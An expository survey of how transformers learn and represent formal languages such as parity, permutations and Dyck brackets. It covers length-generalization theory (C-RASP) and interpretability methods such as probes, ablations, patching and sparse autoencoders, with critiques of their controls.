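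The parity networks failed as the counting method predicts. In training, each token was 1 with probability 0.5, so a 100-token sequence contained between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time. When Liu and colleagues changed this probability but kept the length at 100, the networks' accuracy fell, while an LSTM (a recurrent network) remained perfectly accurate. The networks' errors occurred on sequences with unusual numbers of ones.

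Transformers lost accuracy quickly on parity and Dyck sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position codes at random during training, so that training covered every code used in the test, helped but did not solve the problem. Training the transformer to write out each intermediate state and to favour recent tokens did solve it. The network then takes one step per token, as the automaton does.

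### Two ways to track permutations

The parity result suggests that the pattern of a model's errors can reveal its algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested this idea much more thoroughly in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every move in sequences of 100 moves. They mostly started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. Before looking at the results, they listed four candidate algorithms and predicted how each would look under several tests.

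One candidate algorithm takes one step per layer, so a model of this size could handle only the first dozen or so moves. Another uses a constant number of layers, like the pair of counters above. A third, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then fours, as in the table. The last, the parity-associative algorithm, first works out whether the arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps away from the start, then finds the rest by combining groups of moves. With three objects, parity narrows six possible arrangements to three.

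The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and one matching the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no sign of the other two algorithms, even for three objects, where a constant number of layers would have been enough.

Two of their tests need only the model's output. In the first, they measured the sequence length at which accuracy dropped below 98% for the full arrangement and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in associative models, but parity-associative models predicted parity correctly on longer sequences than they did the full arrangement. In the second, they compared training curves. Parity-associative models learned parity for the whole training length before they learned the arrangements, while associative models improved at both together.

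Tests of the models' internal activations gave consistent results. Li and colleagues changed the first move in a sequence, ran the model, and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at a chosen layer. In associative models, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the number of moves combined. In parity-associative models, restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers often recovered everything about the answer except its parity. A linear probe could read parity from the early or middle layers of parity-associative models, but only from the last layer, if at all, in associative models. Some early attention heads in parity-associative models also attended mainly to odd moves.

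These independent tests agree, which is good evidence that two distinct mechanisms exist. However, Li and colleagues say that each signature is necessary but not sufficient for its algorithm, so the models may do something more complicated that shares these features.

The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if not. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues classified the models in these comparisons by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps and did not repeat the internal tests, so the proportions are less certain than the existence of the two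 groups.

Associative models usually generalized better, but they also became unreliable not far beyond the training length. Twelve layers that each double the number of moves covered could in principle handle 4,096 moves, so the number of layers doesn't explain the drop in reliability.

### When to expect success on longer strings

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, tried to predict which languages a transformer can learn from short strings and then handle at greater lengths. They used C-RASP, a small programming language for what transformers can count and compare. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Dyck-1 needs only a few lines:

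- opens(i) = number of `(` up to position i
- closes(i) = number of `)` up to position i
- bad(i) = true if closes(i) > opens(i)
- accept if opens = closes at the end and bad was never true

On `( ) ) (`, both counts end at 2, but bad is true at position 3, so the program rejects the string.

Neither parity nor the flip-flop language has a C-RASP program. In the flip-flop language, the answer depends on the last symbol that was not an "ignore" symbol. Transformers can represent both languages for any given length, but C-RASP has no operation for finding the most recent position that meets a condition, however far back it is.

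A program can handle Dyck-(k,D) by counting, even though the top of the stack can be any distance back. For each depth and bracket type, it subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. After `( [ ] ( ) [`, the brackets that opened at depth 2 are `[`, `(` and `[`, and those that closed there are `]` and `)`. The difference is 1 for square brackets and 0 for round ones, so the open bracket at depth 2 is `[`. This procedure is another candidate algorithm for Dyck-(k,D), and it doesn't use stack-like attention.

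The number of counters grows with D, so a program of this kind covers longer strings but not deeper ones. Huang and colleagues' communication bound shows that no C-RASP program can work without a cap on depth. If a language has a C-RASP program, a summary of the first half of a length-n string is enough to process the second half, and the size of that summary is proportional to log n. With two bracket types and no cap, the first half could consist of n/2 opening brackets, and the summary would have to record the type of every one.

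Huang and colleagues prove that, under an idealized form of training, length generalization eventually succeeds for any language with a C-RASP program. They assume a sequence of transformers that each fit all strings up to half their maximum length perfectly while minimizing a measure of complexity. Once the maximum length passes some unknown threshold, each transformer is correct on all strings up to its full maximum. Real training uses a sample of strings and a different objective. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but notes that no general method can compute how long the training strings must be.

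The predictions have held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150, counting a string as correct only if every prediction in it was correct. They found programs for 13 of 17 finite-state languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer strings on those 13 languages but not on the other four.

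Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, gave a method for deciding whether any finite-state language has a C-RASP program, and tested the prediction on 125 languages. They trained transformers on strings of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for languages with a program and fell quickly for the others. For each language, they chose the network settings that did best on the longest strings, then plotted the best of up to five successful training runs. The failures are convincing because even the most favourable choice did not generalize, but the results are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary training run succeeds.

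One of their examples, the language of strings made by joining copies of `( )` and `( ( ) )` in any order, falls just outside the boundary. The depth is 1 after both `(` and `( ( )`, but another bracket may open only after `(`. Adding `) (` to either prefix allows another opening bracket, while adding `) ( ( )` forbids it. The network therefore has to track which of these pieces came last, much as in the flip-flop language. Yang and colleagues prove that every finite-state language with a program meets a simple algebraic condition, and this language fails it. A network that could read the last three brackets in order could handle the language easily, but Yang and colleagues gave their networks no position codes, so their exact boundary doesn't carry over to language models that have them.

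### The gap between what a network can express and what it learns

Parity shows this gap most clearly. A one-layer solution exists for every length, yet training on short strings doesn't produce a network that works on long ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows the same gap across a wider set of tasks. Transformers can express all of these tasks in principle, but length generalization varies greatly between them, in line with whether each task can be expressed in C-RASP.

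Performance on short strings is also a poor guide to which trained network will generalize. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) reports results for transformers trained with several objectives and validated on strings of different lengths. In one set of results, the transformers scored 93% to 97% on short test strings and 56% to 76% on long ones. The best individual runs reached as much as 92% on the long strings, so training could find better solutions, but performance on short strings was not a reliable way to identify them.

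Changing a transformer's architecture can extend what it can express. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can recognize any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers about log n times, where n is the input length, and has enough blank tokens after the input as working space. The general construction needs on the order of n⁶ blanks, which is impractical. For unambiguous languages, on the order of n³ is enough if the layers repeat about (log n)² times. In the paper's experiments, networks with repeated layers and blanks beat ordinary ones by a modest 4 to 8 percentage points on harder languages such as Dyck-2.

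*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the C-RASP account. It sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond roughly to setting a variable once, overwriting it, updating it from its own value (as in x = x + 5), and setting it from another variable. Transformers trained on these tasks failed to generalize even at the easiest level, although Yang and colleagues prove that every language at that level has a C-RASP program. The cause could be sequence length, since the benchmark includes sequences of up to 64,000 state changes, compared with 500 tokens in Yang and colleagues' tests. The training strings may also have been too short for Huang and colleagues' guarantee to apply. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right. Large commercial models did well on the two easier levels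 and much worse on the other two as sequences grew longer.

### Whether an exact parallel algorithm is a shortcut

Liu and colleagues' definition of a shortcut includes combining moves in pairs and the two-layer Dyck algorithm. It covers almost anything a transformer could do with a long string, because a 12-layer network can't take 100 steps in a row. Many researchers instead use the word for a rule that works only because of some accident of the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can learn a shortcut in both senses if it learns a valid parallel method only for the values that training happened to cover.

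Whether a method works on longer sequences therefore depends partly on which intermediate values it uses. Three objects have six arrangements, so combining groups of moves involves only 36 different pairs of functions, all of which appear many times in training. Longer sequences need more layers but no new pairs. The counting method for parity, however, produces new counts as strings get longer, and training doesn't determine what the network does with them. If a network actually combined functions and was exact at every length its layers allowed, "parallel algorithm" would be a more accurate name than "shortcut". "Shortcut" is accurate for the parity counter, even if it makes no errors on the test set.

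Perfect accuracy on ordinary test strings doesn't show whether a model has learned the rule or a shortcut. Liu and colleagues' parity experiment can distinguish them because it changed the number of 1s while keeping the string length the same. That change would not have affected a network that combined functions in pairs.

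## Finding stack variables inside a model and testing whether it uses them

A network's activations can contain a variable that has no effect on its output. For example, an attention head that averages over the prefix computes roughly the nesting depth divided by the prefix length, whether or not any later step uses it. After finding a variable with a probe, researchers therefore have to intervene on it to test whether the output depends on it.

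### Reading a variable with a probe

A linear probe estimates a variable s from the activation vector h at one position:

ŝ = w · h + b

The investigator fits the weights w and the offset b on some strings, using the true values of s from the grammar, and then tests the probe on other strings. If the variable is a category, such as a bracket type, the probe computes one such score for each category and picks the highest.

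Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed networks trained on the counter languages Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Each network had one layer with four attention heads and had learned to predict the set of legal next tokens on strings of 2 to 50 tokens. A separate probe for each bracket type estimated that type's depth from the network's final 64-dimensional vector. Even the linear probes were highly accurate.

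A probe can score well by memorizing its training data, so a second probe was fitted to randomized depths as a control. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. In Nishit Singh's follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, the selectivity of linear probes ranges from 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1 to 85.8 for one of the counters in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Shuffle languages are easier to probe because each depth changes less often. The depths are also lower when several bracket types share 50 tokens, so the probe has fewer values to tell apart.

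Tiwari and colleagues also tried their probes on a network whose algorithm they knew, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights. The probes recovered depth there too. So the method can find depth when it is present, and depth is present in the trained networks. They don't claim that the trained networks use it.

These checks also don't show that training put the depth there. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text and code, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Before any training, a linear probe on an early layer predicted bracket depth with an R² of 0.864. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) A likely reason is that attention in an untrained network is spread fairly evenly, so each head roughly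 averages the prefix. By contrast, R² for the distance back to the top of the stack rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training.

Detecting this problem requires comparing the probe's results with those of the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Randomized labels can't expose it, because the vectors really do contain information about depth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with untrained networks for interpretability methods generally. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. The paper collects similar cases in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

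### Removing a direction

The simplest way to test whether a network uses what a probe has found is to delete it. If w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the ablated vector is

h′ = h − α (w · h) w

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, the investigator puts them in the columns of a matrix U and computes h′ = h − αUUᵀh.

Removing the direction a linear probe uses doesn't always remove the variable. The two-layer algorithm of Yao and colleagues, for example, encodes depth as a point on a quarter circle. With a maximum depth of three, the points for depths 0 to 3 are (0.97, 0.24), (0.83, 0.55), (0.55, 0.83) and (0.24, 0.97). If all depths are equally common, a linear probe uses the direction w = (−0.71, 0.71). Ablating it leaves (0.61, 0.61), (0.69, 0.69), (0.69, 0.69) and (0.61, 0.61), so later steps could still tell depth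 0 from depth 1, though not from depth 3. When an ablation has no effect, the model may therefore still use the variable if a new probe, fitted after the ablation, can recover it.

The same example shows that an ablation can hurt performance even when later layers don't need the depth. No depth has the code (0.61, 0.61), so those layers receive a vector that never occurs in normal operation, and they may fail for that reason alone.

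Singh ablated depth in networks like those of Tiwari and colleagues, trained on Shuffle languages with two, four, six and eight bracket types. The probe for each counter had one row of weights per possible depth. Singh reduced these rows to a single direction (the top right singular vector of the weight matrix) and removed it from the network's final vectors. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell from 100% to nearly zero. Removing random directions as a control had no effect.

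The collapse is smaller than it looks, because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. If a network got 90% of positions right and its errors were independent, only 4% of 30-token strings would be fully correct. Accuracy per position did fall, but much less than accuracy per string.

The random directions are also a weak control. In a 64-dimensional space, removing a random direction removes on average only 1/64 of the squared length of any other direction, so it barely affects whatever the network uses. A stronger control would compare the counters with each other. If the direction for round brackets carries their depth, removing it should spoil predictions about `)` and leave predictions about `]` intact.

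Singh passed the ablated vectors only to the output layer, without rerunning the rest of the network. In a Shuffle language, `)` is legal exactly when the depth of round brackets is above zero, so the final vector has to contain that fact in a form the output layer can read. Removing depth at this point is therefore close to removing the answer. The experiment shows that the output depends on the depth direction, but it doesn't show how the network computes depth or that it keeps a stack.

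Sharma and colleagues ran a similar ablation on languages with many bracket types and got the opposite result. In their main Dyck-(20,10) network, a linear probe's estimates from the second layer correlated with true depth at r = 0.67. In the four harder variants, which have more bracket types or a higher depth cap, the probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. Removing the depth direction in those variants did not reduce long-distance accuracy.

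They also probed for the distance between two brackets in the parse tree. In the Dyck-(20,10) network, removing two of the probe's directions did not change accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. Removing eight of the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 49 for eight random ones. Random directions overlap a little with everything the output layer uses, including bracket type, whereas the distance directions seem to lie mostly outside it. These results are weak evidence about whether the network uses distance, because the probe fit badly, with an R² of −0.17 even on ordinary test strings, and removing its directions may leave most of the variable in place.

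### Cutting an attention link

Attention knockout tests a route instead of a direction. To stop position i from attending to position j in one head, the investigator sets score(i, j) to −∞ before the softmax. The weight a(i, j) becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1:

a′(i, m) = a(i, m) / (1 − a(i, j)) for every other position m

In the networks of Sharma and colleagues, the single head in the second layer puts about 98% or more of its weight on the top of the stack. Cutting that link in the harder variants lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Subtracting the drop in each variant from its original accuracy shows what the networks could still do:

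| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the cut | Guessing the type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The networks do no better than guessing, so no other part of them supplies the type of a distant bracket. This is much stronger evidence than a nonspecific drop in performance would be.

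However, the random link is a poor comparison. When 98% of the weight is on one position, roughly 75 others share the remaining 2%, so a typical link carries less than a thousandth of the weight and cutting it could hardly have any effect. Cutting the link under test also has a side effect. Once the 98% is gone, the formula multiplies the remaining weights by about 50, and the head passes on a mixture of irrelevant brackets. This doesn't matter much here, because accuracy at the guessing level means that the type is gone either way. In a network that lost only some of its accuracy, it would be hard to know how much of the loss came from the unnatural mixture.

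### Patching and swapping values between two runs

Activation patching avoids unnatural inputs to some extent, because it replaces an activation with one from another real run. The investigator runs the network on a clean string and on a corrupted version of it, copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the clean output returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

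Each term is a measure of the output, such as the network's preference for the original closing bracket over the alternative. Sharma and colleagues corrupted strings by changing the type of one opening bracket, then patched the position where the network predicts the matching closing bracket. They patched at five points: after the embedding, and after the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer. Recovery was essentially 0 at every point before the second layer's attention and 1 from there on.

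Three of these five values follow from the architecture: the 0 after the embedding and the 1s after the second layer's attention and feed-forward steps. The embedding at the patched position is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. After the last attention step, the model processes each position separately, so a patched position must produce the clean output, as Sharma and colleagues note. The zeros after the first layer's attention and feed-forward steps are the informative results, because patching there would have restored the answer if the first layer had already fetched the bracket type.

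An interchange intervention goes further by predicting a particular new output. The investigator chooses a variable V in a candidate algorithm and a place in the network that supposedly holds it, and then runs the network on a base string and a source string. Copying the activation from the source run into the base run should have the same effect as changing V in the algorithm:

network(base, with h from source) = algorithm(base, with V from source)

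The share of string pairs for which this holds is the interchange accuracy.

For example, take the prefixes `( [ ( )` and `( ( ( )` in Dyck-(2,3), with the first as the base and the second as the source. They differ only in the second bracket, which is the top of the stack in both. The next closing bracket must therefore be `]` after the base and `)` after the source. The two-layer algorithm computes depth in layer one and uses it in layer two to find the top of the stack, so it makes these predictions for the base run:

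| Copied from the source run | Effect according to the algorithm | Closing bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | `]` |
| Vector at position 4 after layer one | None, because the depth is 2 in both runs | `]` |
| Vector at position 2 after layer one | Changes the type stored there | `)` |
| Output of the layer-two head at position 4 | Changes the type it retrieved | `)` |

Swapping the vector at position 4 after layer one distinguishes this algorithm from one that carries the whole stack forward from token to token. If that vector already contained the stack, copying it would also copy the source's `(`, and the network would predict `)`. The patching results agree with the two-layer algorithm, since copying in the clean vector had no effect until after the second layer's attention.

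The investigator can't test depth with these two prefixes, because it is 2 in both runs. The source could instead be `( [ ]`, which leaves one bracket open. If the investigator copies only its depth code into position 4 of the base run, the second layer should retrieve the latest opening bracket at depth 1, which is the `(` at position 1, and predict `)` instead of `]`. The investigator can therefore predict which mistake the network will make, whereas with an ablation they can predict only that it will do worse. A network that was merely disturbed would be unlikely to make that specific mistake consistently.

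Copying only the depth code means changing only the directions that carry it:

h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that patching part of a vector in this way can mislead by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for square brackets and 1 for round ones, but no later step uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but changing it would affect a later step. Swapping the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a source of (1, 0) into a base of (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes the output, possibly to the predicted answer, but only because the second coordinate has taken a value it never has in a normal run.

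Searching for the directions that make the swaps succeed creates a related problem. The same paper cites work showing that such methods can fit an algorithm even to random networks. The search must therefore use simple mappings, and the swaps must also succeed on new strings and fail when the weights are random.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

Singh and Sharma and colleagues made almost the same change. Both removed depth near the output, and one set of networks collapsed while the other was unaffected. Much of the difference comes from what each language requires at that point and from what each experiment scored:

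| | Shuffle-k | Dyck-(k,D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal closing brackets | Every type whose own depth is above zero | The type at the top of the stack |
| Other uses of depth in the output | None | No opening at the cap, no closing at depth zero |
| What the experiment scored | The full set of legal tokens | The type of distant closing brackets |

The six depths determine the answer in Shuffle-6, but in Dyck-(20,10), knowing that four brackets are open doesn't help a network choose among 20 types. The final vector still has to show whether the depth is zero or at the cap, but long-distance accuracy doesn't count mistakes about either. A network could lose its depth information at the last step, open an eleventh bracket and still get a perfect score. A fairer test would measure the probability the network gives to an opening bracket at depth 10, before and after the ablation.

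The ablation may also have been unable to detect use at all. Sharma and colleagues removed the top-of-stack direction from the same vectors and again found only a small effect, although a probe could read the type from them with 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But what the head retrieves can reach the output only through the residual stream, so the final vector must carry the type. More likely, the ablation removed too little, since twenty types can occupy up to 19 independent directions and deleting a few would leave most types distinguishable. If the method can't detect the use of a variable that the output certainly depends on, its failure to detect the use of depth isn't good evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

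The model could also use depth earlier. The two-layer algorithm needs depth mainly in the queries and keys of the second layer. Once the head has retrieved the right bracket, choosing the closing type no longer requires depth, so removing depth from the second layer's output is too late to affect the retrieval.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by projecting the probe's directions through the matrices that produce the queries and keys, then removing those components and recomputing attention. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 directions, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Keeping only those components also harmed the attention, so they are necessary for finding the bracket but not sufficient. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the information the probes decode, which contradicts any general claim that this information is unused.

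The result is less clear about depth in particular. The 8 to 32 removed directions probably came from the distance probe, since a linear probe for depth provides only one. Distance in the parse tree depends only partly on depth. Sharma and colleagues also compare the effect with the weak effect of ablating the residual stream, not with the effect of removing equally many random directions from the queries and keys. This random control matters because, in the residual stream, removing random directions did more damage than removing the distance directions. Swapping the depth code, as in the example above, would be a more direct test.

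So for Dyck-(k,D), the experiments support only the claim that choosing the type of a closing bracket does not depend on the probed depth direction in the last layer. They do not show whether the network needs depth to find the matching opening bracket.

Ji and colleagues intervened earlier in a much larger network. They tested Pythia-1B on Dyck-(4,16) and modelled the stack's contribution to the activations as a sum over its slots, with one term for whether a slot is occupied and another for the type of bracket in it. For six slots and four types, this gives 24 directions. They removed these directions from the outputs of eight components in layers 1 to 5 and let the rest of the network run. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while five random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. (The starting accuracy is low partly because the model often predicts another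 opening bracket, which is legal at most of these positions.)

Removing the directions from all eight components together lowered accuracy by 46.6 points. Testing only one component at a time would have made the directions look much less important. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when they were removed from the feed-forward step of layer 1 alone, rose by 0.4 for that of layer 2 and fell by 18.7 for that of layer 3. Several components evidently write overlapping information, so the others can make up for the loss of one. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a stack-like code, but it does not isolate depth, because the 24 directions contain both the occupied slots and the bracket types.

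### Sparse autoencoders on formal languages

Probes can find only the variables that an investigator thinks of testing. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring components in the activations without labels. It turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, called latents, and reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most latents at zero, in the hope that each latent will stand for one meaningful property. Nobody has a list of the correct properties for natural text, so Menon, Krueger and colleagues tried the method on two-layer transformers trained on Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024).

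They found latents that match variables of the grammars. One Dyck-2 latent became active above a certain nesting depth, and others took related values at an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. In the arithmetic language, where operators come before their arguments, one latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string, as after `+ 3`. In the English fragment, they found latents for each part of speech.

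Menon and colleagues then set a latent to a fixed value at every token and let the network continue. If the arithmetic latent controlled the count, forcing it to be high should have made the network stop after one more expression. But a prefix that needed four more expressions got four, whether the latent was at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. Forcing the adjective latent also had essentially no effect on the English output. In the arithmetic language, the network still produced legal strings more than 99% of the time when it ran on the reconstruction x̂ with the best settings, so bad reconstruction doesn't explain the failure. The count is probably available from other latents as well, or the second layer may recompute it from the earlier tokens. The autoencoders lost more on Dyck-2, where only about half of the generated strings remained legal on average, even with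 the best settings.

To encourage latents that affect the output, they added a term to the training objective. With g(z) for the network's output from latents z, and λ for a random number between 0 and 1, the term penalizes the squared difference between

g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) and λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

for two similar tokens in the same string. Latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs then had the expected effects, although strong interventions also made the sentences ungrammatical. The term did not produce such latents for Dyck-2 or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues give a plausible explanation: the term favours latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. What can follow an adjective in their grammar is always the same, whereas what can follow a bracket depends on earlier tokens that the network has to find by attention.

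*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same English grammar to compare types of sparse autoencoder. In every type except SpaDE, some latents were active together across different parts of speech. So an autoencoder may fail to separate a grammar's categories even when they are few and known, and the result depends on the autoencoder's design.

### A checklist for claiming that a model uses a variable

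Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each kind of evidence supports only certain claims. A probe supports the claim that a variable is decodable at some place in the network. An ablation or patch supports the claim that changing this place changes the output under the tested conditions. Neither establishes that the place is the only mechanism, or that the result holds for other inputs. For the formal languages discussed here, a claim that a network uses a variable is well supported if the investigators can show the following:

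1. The grammar or a candidate algorithm specifies what the network needs the variable for, and at which step.
2. The probe does clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, and it also beats a probe fitted to randomized labels.
3. The intervention comes before the step that is supposed to use the variable, and the later layers run again afterwards.
4. The score counts the mistakes that losing the variable should cause, such as opening a bracket at the cap for depth.
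5. The same method detects a variable that the network certainly uses. On the final vector of a Dyck network, bracket type can serve this purpose.
6. Control interventions change the activations by a similar amount. For a direction, this could be the direction of another counter, and for an attention link, another link with substantial weight.
7. If an ablation has no effect, a newly fitted probe can no longer recover the variable, and removing it from all the components that write it, together, has no effect either.
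8. Swapping the variable's value between two runs produces the specific output that the algorithm predicts, including no change where it predicts none. This holds on new strings and fails in a network with random weights.
9. The result recurs in networks trained from other random starting points. One of Sharma and colleagues' networks reached similar accuracy with its first layer doing the retrieval, so cutting a link in the second layer would have tested the wrong place.

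## Why one language can be solved by many different circuits

A circuit that explains one trained network may be absent from another that solves the same language equally well. Wen and colleagues proved which attention patterns allow a two-layer transformer to predict the next bracket in Dyck-(k,D) perfectly, then trained networks to see which patterns occur. They were criticizing what they call "myopic" interpretability, which tries to explain a network from one attention pattern or weight matrix at a time.

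### What the second layer has to cancel

The proof covers networks with a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Networks with richer first layers can only have more solutions, so this strong restriction doesn't weaken the argument.

After an opening bracket, the top of the stack is that bracket itself, so its type is already available. The second layer has to retrieve the type from earlier in the prefix only after a closing bracket. Pairs that have already been matched don't affect the answer, so whatever they add to the attention head's output has to cancel.

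Each bracket adds its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A pair cancels if the two value vectors point in opposite directions and the weights make up for any difference in length. The value vectors are the same for every query, so the ratio of the two weights must also be the same, whichever closing bracket is attending. Softmax weights are exponentials of the scores, so a fixed ratio of weights means a fixed difference in scores. For every matched pair, and for any two closing brackets x and y,

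score(x, open) − score(x, close) = score(y, open) − score(y, close)

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. For example, if the closing bracket of a pair always gets three times the weight of the opening bracket, the pair cancels when the closing bracket's value vector is a third as long as the opening bracket's.

The simplest case gives every position the same weight. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, and a closing bracket has the opposite value to the bracket it closes. After the prefix `( [ ] [ ( )`, the head adds up:

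| Token | Depth of its pair | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | none | 0 |
| `(` | 1 | + round₁ |
| `[` | 2 | + square₂ |
| `]` | 2 | − square₂ |
| `[` | 2 | + square₂ |
| `(` | 3 | + round₃ |
| `)` | 3 | − round₃ |
| Sum | | round₁ + square₂ |

The sum contains exactly the two brackets that are still open. The head outputs a seventh of this sum, and layer normalisation removes the factor of 1/7. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward part looks up the type stored for depth 2 and allows `]`.

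To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that the cancellation is slightly off and each `[ ]` at depth 2 leaves behind 0.1 of its value. The prefixes `( [ ] [ ] … [ ]` and `[ [ ] [ ] … [ ]` require different closing brackets next. The first bracket contributes 1 in its own direction, while the leftovers add up to 1 after ten pairs and 100 after 1,000 pairs. Normalisation then shrinks the first bracket's share to about 1%. With enough pairs, the two prefixes produce almost the same vector, and a continuous feed-forward part has to give almost the same prediction for both. Any leftover therefore causes errors on long enough strings. Wen and colleagues compare this argument to the pumping lemma, a theorem that every long enough string of a finite-state language contains a piece that can be repeated without leaving the language.

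### A solution with uniform attention

Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the scores satisfy the balance condition and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some choice of value vectors and feed-forward part makes the network optimal at every length. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its scores are equal. A two-layer transformer can therefore generate Dyck-(k,D) with uniform attention in both layers and no position encoding.

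This network still needs a start token. Without one, `(` and `( (` have the same average, so the first layer can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 2. With a start token, the averages differ because opening brackets make up 1/2 of the first prefix and 2/3 of the second.

The second layer computes the same differences as the counting program for Dyck-(k,D) in C-RASP, with one counter for each combination of type and depth. Only the feed-forward part interprets the counters. In the proof, this part has six layers instead of the usual two, and its width grows in proportion to k²D². Four of the layers work out the type of the top of the stack, and the other two turn this into probabilities. Wen and colleagues say that the construction could probably be smaller. An attention map of the network would therefore show no pattern, although the network handles nesting perfectly. Wen and colleagues also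 trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

The theorem assumes that layer normalisation acts on the attention output before the network adds it to the residual stream. In the standard GPT layout, normalisation comes after the addition. The remaining signal then shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a string of length n, so the construction no longer works at every length.

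The minimal first layer also rules out stack-like attention. In the prefix above, the two `[` tokens have the same type and depth, so they reach the second layer as identical vectors and must get equal attention weight, even though only the second is still open. The network of Yao and colleagues can distinguish them because its attention scores include position. The theorem therefore shows that other solutions exist, not that they are more common than the stack-like one.

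A second theorem extends to networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. In these networks, a matched pair can leave behind at most an amount proportional to 1/N. The theorem defines "nearly optimal" very strictly because the proof has to exclude errors on even the rarest strings. For Dyck-(2,4) with an opening probability of 0.5, the shortest strings it covers have 33 tokens, and the loss must be within about 10⁻⁴⁰ of the optimum. No trained network comes close to this, so experiments are needed to find out what real networks do.

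Wen and colleagues' last theorem shows that inspecting a single weight matrix can't always reveal which function a transformer computes. If a transformer with random weights is wider than some target network and four times as deep, then with high probability one can make it closely imitate the target just by setting some of its weights to zero. Many layers of the pruned network only pass their input along, and these layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any single weight matrix, there are two pruned networks that share that matrix exactly but compute different functions. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in trained networks, and it doesn't apply to methods that follow a computation through several layers.

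### How much trained networks differ

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on complete Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of the same kind. But their second-layer attention maps varied with the random initialization, and most did not track the last unclosed opening bracket, which is the top of the stack.

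To measure the variation between two networks, Wen and colleagues added up the squared differences between their attention weights on the prefix `[ [ [ [ ] ] ] ] ( ( ( ( ) ) ) )`. They then averaged over networks from 40 random starting points:

| Networks | Average attention variation |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |
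| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

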